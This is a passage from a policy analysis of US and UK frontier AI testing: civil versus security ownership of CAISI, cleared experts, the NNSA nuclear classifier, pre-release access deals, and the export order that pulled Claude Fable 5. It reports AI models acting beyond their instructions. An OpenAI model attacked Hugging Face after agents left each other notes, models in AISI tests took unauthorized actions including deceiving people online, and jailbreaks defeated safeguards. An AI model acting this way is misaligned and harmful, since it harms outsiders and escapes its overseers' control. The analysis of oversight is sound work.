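Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the first bill, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. Accounts differ on why his bill was limited to $20 million. FedScoop reported that he proposed $100 million in committee and withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources said a House rule blocked any sum above a ceiling set by appropriators. Under either account, the limit had nothing to do with whether CAISI was a civil or a security body.

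Besides foreign threats, Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. He called the incident a "loss of control". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have supported the larger sum. Members of both parties were therefore willing to consider much more money for a civil body, partly because of an accident.

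Some lawmakers have also considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer, although nobody expects a move soon. A move to the Department of War would directly test whether security ownership brings money. The centre would gain only if the money were new, as contributions to the ozone fund had to be, and reserved for its safety work. Otherwise, the Pentagon could fund CAISI by cutting its own existing tests, or assign the centre's staff to speeding up military use of AI.

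## Cleared expertise: what secret knowledge adds to model testing

A model can describe a weapon fluently and still get the physics or chemistry wrong. Anyone testing whether it gives real help has to know what a dangerous answer looks like, and for some weapons that knowledge is secret. Testers then need a security clearance, the government's permission to see secret information after a background check. Supporters of national-security ownership count cleared experts among the resources a civil institute would lack.

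### Which tests need secrets

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about them is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as anyone produces it, even outside government. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*. A chatbot might combine public facts in the same way. A tester without a clearance could not confirm that the result was right, and a cleared expert who told the developer it was wrong would reveal something about the correct design.

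Some cyber tests need access to secret systems as well as secret knowledge. In June 2026 an unnamed American official said that intelligence agencies had tested Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, on highly secure government computers. Mythos found certain weaknesses within hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. A university or private testing company could not have run that test alone.

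The need for cleared expertise is weaker in chemistry and biology, where much of the science is already in journals, although governments also hold secret intelligence on what hostile groups have tried to make. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring models) meant to help government agencies judge chemistry risks. The company produced it through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). At least some testing for dangerous chemistry can therefore rely on published work.

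### What the 2024 memorandum set up

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided model testing between civil and security bodies. The White House assigned nuclear risk to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

| Hazard | Who leads | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
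| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, system autonomy | CAISI | Unclassified |
| Cyberattacks | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Classified |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Classified and unclassified |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI plan together | Classified |

The NSA and the NNSA each had 120 days to develop their tests. The NNSA then had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model. Agencies were to send their results to CAISI within another 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and CAISI was to tell developers about any serious danger. The security agencies would supply secret knowledge, and CAISI, a civil institute, would deal with the companies.

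System autonomy, a model's ability to act on its own, is the item in the table closest to loss of control. The White House assigned it to CAISI's unclassified programme and left it out of its instructions for classified tests. It did tell the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to prioritise AI safety research, including ways to study a model's internal workings, but set no deadline.

The planners also had to make sure that nobody mistook the biological and chemical tests for weapons development. A foreign government is more likely to make that mistake if a defence agency runs the tests, so security ownership has a diplomatic disadvantage that a civil laboratory could partly avoid.

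By autumn 2026 CAISI was still the companies' main contact for testing, but the NSA's role had grown. Executive Order 14409 had given the NSA's director the power to set the classified cyber test and to decide which models meet the test's threshold. In August the agency's deputy director said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA also planned to reorganize around five mission centres, one of them for AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*).

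In October the White House planned to take three senior officials from CAISI, who would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

### How TRAINS lends experts to CAISI

TRAINS, the taskforce that CAISI chairs, was the main way security agencies' knowledge reached civil testing. Its first members included the CDAO, the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency and ten Energy Department national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The National Institutes of Health, a civil medical research body, also joined, so not all of the taskforce's specialist knowledge came from security agencies. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were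 taking part.

Members lend CAISI their specialists, computers and laboratories. They work with its staff to develop tests, assess risks and red-team models, which involves trying to make a model do something dangerous. That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let TRAINS experts take part in evaluations and allow testing in classified environments (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but that total does not show how many needed secret knowledge.

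NIST listed mainly weapons, cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as hazards for the taskforce. It left the list open but did not name loss of control.

### The nuclear classifier

NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case of cleared experts improving a safeguard. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would give out dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

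After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or harmless. NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish questions about making nuclear weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a low enough level of secrecy to share with Anthropic, whose engineers turned it into the classifier.

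Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

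In Anthropic's preliminary results, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed concerning prompts, which made up 3.8 per cent of the whole set and 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts. This implies that about 73 per cent of the prompts were concerning. With 300 prompts, that would be about 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless ones.

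Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms will be rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would have about a 45 per cent chance of getting all eighty right. At that error rate, 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear subjects would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and reviewers might struggle to find a few real threats among them.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those discussions. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified them as talk about the news. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is a better test than artificial prompts, but the red-teamers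 asked deliberately concerning questions, and a real weapon-builder would have more reason to disguise theirs.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Phillips's student design weakens this argument because it shows that sensitive results can come from public sources. But building a weapon takes much more than a design, including uranium, which a chatbot can't supply. Settling the disagreement would require NNSA's findings on what Claude could do without the classifier, and those findings are likely to be secret.

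NNSA contributed knowledge that Anthropic could not have gained by hiring on the open market, but Anthropic owned the model and built the tool. The company said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other companies could copy it if they chose.

The partnership was also easy to disrupt, and a dispute over military use put this nuclear safeguard in doubt. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from defence or federal contracts as a security danger. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reports that an NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing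 all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

### Britain's defence and intelligence partners

Britain's civil institute also uses knowledge from security bodies. When the UK government renamed AISI in February 2025, it said the institute would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. AISI would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. The government did not say how many cleared specialists these partners would lend, so the announcement is better evidence of AISI's plans than of the partnerships' results.

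Security agencies also depend on AISI. In April 2026 the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios reporting relayed in *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026). Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 organizations because of the model's hacking abilities. The NSA was reportedly among them and was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation. British intelligence agencies got something they needed from a civil institute, which is the opposite of what supporters of security ownership would expect.

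### Expertise that clearances do not supply

A security clearance gives people access to secrets but not expertise in how AI systems fail. Most specialists in loss of control work at AI companies, universities and non-profits. Biden's memorandum acknowledged that the government was short of AI talent and directed agencies to seek outside research partners. AISI has done much the same with its alignment grants.

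Brandon Williams, head of the nuclear-weapons agency NNSA, said in 2026 that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI because industry invests far more, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency had been one of the world's leading customers for powerful computers for 30 years.

Security professionals see a similar gap. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 of them. According to the foreword, respondents agreed that the government lacks dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems, but disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered. A majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept, so indifference does not seem to explain the gap. The result about catastrophic risk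 calls for some caution because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, supported the survey.

Clearance rules make the shortage worse. The American government normally grants clearances only to citizens, while many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Releases Memorandum on Advancing U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the White House wanted to attract highly skilled noncitizens to American AI work. The memorandum encouraged faster clearances, which help citizens who are waiting but not foreign researchers who are ineligible. If all testing required clearances, the government would lose some of the people best able to study loss of control.

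Classified testing also needs suitable computers. In 2026 American intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos was reportedly the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks because it could run on older chips. The shortage is probably temporary. The White House had approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to congressional approval, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. NNSA (2026) has since opened a cloud for secret and restricted nuclear data with Amazon Web Services.

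Secrecy itself is harder to fix, because outsiders can't check a secret benchmark. It makes sense to keep some questions hidden, because they might help an attacker and developers could train a model to pass them. But if the questions are badly chosen or the threshold is wrong, only the people who set them can notice.

The Mythos exercise had this problem. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The unnamed official said only that Mythos had found weaknesses in that time, which does not mean it could exploit them. The difference matters a great deal for judging the danger, but the NSA declined to comment. In the dispute over the ozone hole, by contrast, rival scientists could examine the measurements that settled it.

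### Borrowing experts without a change of owner

Supporters of civil ownership reply that an institute can borrow cleared staff without belonging to the agency that employs them. TRAINS, AISI's partnerships and the nuclear classifier all support this reply, which weakens premise 3 of the case for security ownership, that civil bodies could not supply enough. The civil institute would still need some cleared employees of its own, because its partners could tell uncleared staff their verdict but not the reasons for it.

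A civilian body can borrow cleared experts only while security agencies are willing to lend them, and supporters of security ownership can argue that a security agency in charge would not have to ask. The Anthropic dispute supports this argument less than it might seem to. Trump's order covered federal agencies generally, and moving CAISI into the Pentagon would have put it inside the department that was fighting with the company. The NSA did keep using Mythos, but that is different from publishing or acting on the model's flaws. A bigger problem for the civilian side is that CAISI still has no permanent head and is badly placed to direct specialists from much larger agencies.

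The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes an independent check on the NSA. It objects that the agency's director both writes and applies the standard, so no technically qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The Pentagon would name federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government under contracts that restrict other work. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

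The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. They don't depend on developers for funding, so they would have no financial stake in whether a model is judged dangerous. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorize cloud services that an outside assessor has checked. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon.

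That existing relationship also limits the assessors' independence. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in March 2026 federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work. An assessor in that position might readily tell the NSA that a test question was faulty, but find it harder to say that the Pentagon was testing for the wrong hazard. The proposal would also repair a cyber benchmark, so the assessors would examine loss of control only where it involved hacking. Covering the rest would require a broader mandate and people without security clearances.

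## Access: how governments came to test models before release

Pre-deployment evaluation, in which outsiders test a frontier model before its public release, depends on the developer's cooperation, because evaluators have to run the model to judge how dangerous it is and only the developer can give them access. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand access, but in Britain and the United States companies have mostly given it by agreement. Supporters of security ownership expect companies to give access more readily to officials who represent national security.

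### Early promises and the first agreements

Companies first promised governments access to their models in the name of safety. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. That year the Biden White House also obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). In November Sunak held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where a group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The tests were to cover national security as well as safety and harm to society.

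The Bletchley promise had no legal force and did not specify how much access companies should give. Five months later, according to press reports, most of the companies had not let AISI test a new model before release. By then AISI had ample money and the prime minister's personal backing, but these were not enough to get it access quickly.

The American agreements were more specific. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Both companies agreed to provide major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out two weaknesses: the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests, and they left out other frontier developers.

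### The May 2026 agreements

CAISI filled part of that gap on 5 May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, this time under the label of security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements are also meant to help the government understand international AI competition, which is useful for trade and defence policy but does not in itself reduce risk.

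Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who bypassed it. Testing without safeguards measures that ability. Testers also need the public version to find out whether the safeguards hold.

An unprotected model is also worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models. This is a fair argument for involving security agencies, which have long experience of guarding secrets. CAISI already involves them through TRAINS.

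CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total may also include tests of models already on sale. NIST said the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but gave no examples.

### What the tests found

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before its release, they had tested its biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. The built-in safeguards failed in most cases against publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic had released the model a month earlier, so customers were already using it when the results were published.

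A later American test led directly to a repair. In July 2025 CAISI, a civil body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI's staff early access to learn how the system worked, and they then tried to break into the released version. They found two weaknesses that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and their demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. This is the company's own account, but it describes a specific weakness and repair.

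In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff gave the models internet access and switched off important safeguards against cyberattacks. The models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Several involved deceiving people online. AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they do not amount to 19 separate incidents.

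The researchers still do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets. AISI responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring for its own tests, but these did not change the models. The incident is still useful evidence on loss of control, because nobody had asked the models to attack outsiders. AISI obtained this evidence from an exercise designed to measure misuse, and a tester who scored only whether each attack succeeded could have missed it.

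### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed the final text on 2 June 2026. Its third section sets out how the government is to review frontier models:

1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
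2. **Designation.** The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
3. **Access.** A developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who gets the model early, so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.
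5. **No licensing.** The section does not authorize any compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civil regulator such as NIST. NIST's role did grow slightly during drafting. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the final text, unlike an earlier draft, has the commerce secretary work through NIST's director.

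Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objects that only half of this arrangement is voluntary. He argues that a company can refuse to hand over its model, but cannot refuse to be labelled and cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

However, the label has no legal consequence under the order. The NSA can test a model already on sale without anyone's permission, but it generally needs the developer to volunteer an unreleased one. The label therefore gives the agency little extra power to test models before release.

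Levi and colleagues, who advise businesses at the law firm Skadden, warn that companies that decline to take part could still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming trusted partners. This pressure is strongest on companies that want to sell to the government. The Congressional Research Service expects gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

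### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. Constantin says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people who said that those companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August.

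Nolan's sources described parts of the framework. It covers closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, if they are state of the art and present national-security risks. One source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The government wants models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mix of administration officials will review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and even the developer's staff may have limited access.

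Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. A check before release is more valuable for these models, because a developer cannot recall one once people have copied it. Nolan notes that the exclusion would leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although their developers were never likely to volunteer for an American review.

Critics from different political camps objected to the secrecy:

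- Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work.
- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is wary of regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors.
- Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who is co-sponsoring a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, said that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

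On 10 September the framework was still unpublished. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". He did not say what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything. In August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its test reports, according to the Associated Press. Governments may be learning more from access than they did in 2024, but outsiders have less evidence to judge whether that access reduces risk.

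### Risks outside the benchmark

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, not whether a model can help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although Biden's 2024 memorandum had assigned tests for all three. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. A model could be very useful for such research but score too low on hacking to count as covered under the order.

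CAISI can still examine some of these risks through its own agreements and partnerships. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, has 600 questions on subjects with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, and they were generally about 50 per cent accurate, with the best reaching about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a dangerous use. This reveals a weakness in how models decide when to refuse, which a cyber test would not find. It does not show how much closer a novice would get to a weapon, because many of the answers could be legitimate help for chemists.

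Loss of control is also missing, except where hacking skill makes it worse. Two models with equal hacking ability get the same score even if one stays within its instructions and the other attacks outsiders unprompted, as the models did in AISI's July tests. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, meaning building human values into models, towards protecting AI from external threats.

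Another gap is that companies use new models internally long before they are ready to launch. According to Nolan's summary of a conference talk, OpenAI's researchers traced the attack on Hugging Face to early May 2026, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review of a nearly finished product comes too late to prevent this kind of accident, and the reported limits on staff access would help only during the review.

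### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and make sure the models do not break into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members will receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

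As written, the accord is broader than the NSA's benchmark. It covers biological and chemical dangers, directly addresses accidental hacking, and begins during training, when a developer can still change a model easily. But it does not name a common auditor or a testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. A company that chooses its own auditor can avoid a demanding one. Reporting by CFC makers also began voluntarily, before governments made it compulsory. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine.

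Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator could in principle watch a model develop and see how staff use it internally, instead of receiving a nearly finished model for 30 days. The pledge's value will depend on what the companies let evaluators see and publish, and on whether evaluators can report problems without losing access.

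In the same month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would no longer get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Weeks earlier, Altman had told Axios that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved.

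### What opened the doors

A security label is evidently neither necessary for gaining access to models nor enough to keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 with an American institute that had "safety" in its name. AISI had been using "security" for nineteen months when the two companies reportedly turned it down.

Framing the work as national security may have mattered more in preserving American access after Trump took office. His administration opposed burdensome regulation and could easily have let the 2024 agreements lapse. Instead, CAISI renegotiated them around national security and added three more companies. Supporters of national-security ownership can reasonably say that no other argument would have worked with Trump. But the work stayed in a civil department, so this case supports the security framing without supporting a transfer to the NSA.

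Alarm about particular models explains the 2026 agreements at least as well as the national-security framing does. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* links the May agreements to growing concern in Washington about cyberattacks, and especially about Anthropic's Mythos. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, points out that the White House completed its framework a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. At the signing of the September accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Many of these fears were about security, so it is hard to separate the effect of the framing from that of the events that made it persuasive.

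Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government testers find weaknesses that a developer's staff have missed, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, and bring secret knowledge that the developer cannot buy. A review may also reassure customers. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that buyers would prefer "government-approved" models, giving companies inside the framework an advantage. These motives can lead a company to work with a civil institute as easily as with an intelligence agency. They weaken when a test might delay a launch.

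Premise 2 of the case for security ownership, as it applies to access, therefore has little support so far. When the NSA gained a leading role in June 2026, CAISI already had agreements with five major developers, and Semafor reported that the new framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. The premise would have better support if a developer gave the NSA a model it had refused to give CAISI. However, outsiders might never learn of such a case as long as participants can keep even the existence of a review secret.

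## Compulsion: the 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and its civil alternatives

Voluntary testing lasts only as long as developers agree to it, so supporters of security ownership also want the power to compel them and expect security law to provide it. The American government used a wartime supply law in 2023 to make developers report on safety, and export law in June 2026 to make Anthropic restrict a model already on the market.

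### The reporting duty of 2023

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, mainly so that the government could put its own orders ahead of other customers'. The act also lets officials demand information from companies about the country's industrial base. President Biden relied on that part in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or planned to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report:

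- their training plans, and how they protected the work from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response

The duty covered loss of control as well as misuse. Biden's order defined dangerous models to include those that could escape human control by deceiving people, and it initially required test results on self-replication. But officials could not use the duty to delay a release, however bad the results were.

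In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had begun compelling companies to submit reports. The department later proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The act remained in force, and the Pentagon later threatened to use it against Anthropic in their dispute over military use.

The Commerce Department, a civil body, was using a security power. The duty also proved fragile, since Biden created it and Trump ended it, both without a vote in Congress.

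### Launch and shutdown, 9 to 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and nobody had objected. Both claims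 come only from Anthropic's side.

On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a White House call about something else and then spoke to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios. The White House asked the NSA to help review the finding, and the agency replied that Fable's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

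A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national-security threat without explaining it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used either model. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

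American users, whom the order did not mention, lost access because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and the rule also applied to its own foreign staff. The National Law Review explained that the restriction also covered people who used the models indirectly, through other companies' software. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone.

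### The law behind the order

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China, as Just Security noted, but this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

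The letter cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality, and the letter did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would assist.

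A harder legal problem is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order at least plausible, because the rules also control information needed to develop certain restricted items, and some of a model's answers might count as such information. But the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular kinds of answers. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, called the letter "so badly drafted" that it might not have restricted ordinary chatbot access.

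Commerce has since claimed more power over remote use, issuing a rule in November 2026 that restricts foreign companies' remote access to advanced American chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier lobbied for a law on this, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule concerns chips, so it does not settle whether using a model is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its issue. This complicates the question of who owns export policy, since a civil bureau can evidently keep its legal powers while White House security staff help decide how it uses them.

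### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials argued that the bypass gave the public hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of Trump's June executive order.

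Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no company knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

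The accounts of the phone calls conflict, though perhaps less than it seems. Officials quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said that Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Officials had set a 90-minute deadline and may well have taken a request for more time as a refusal.

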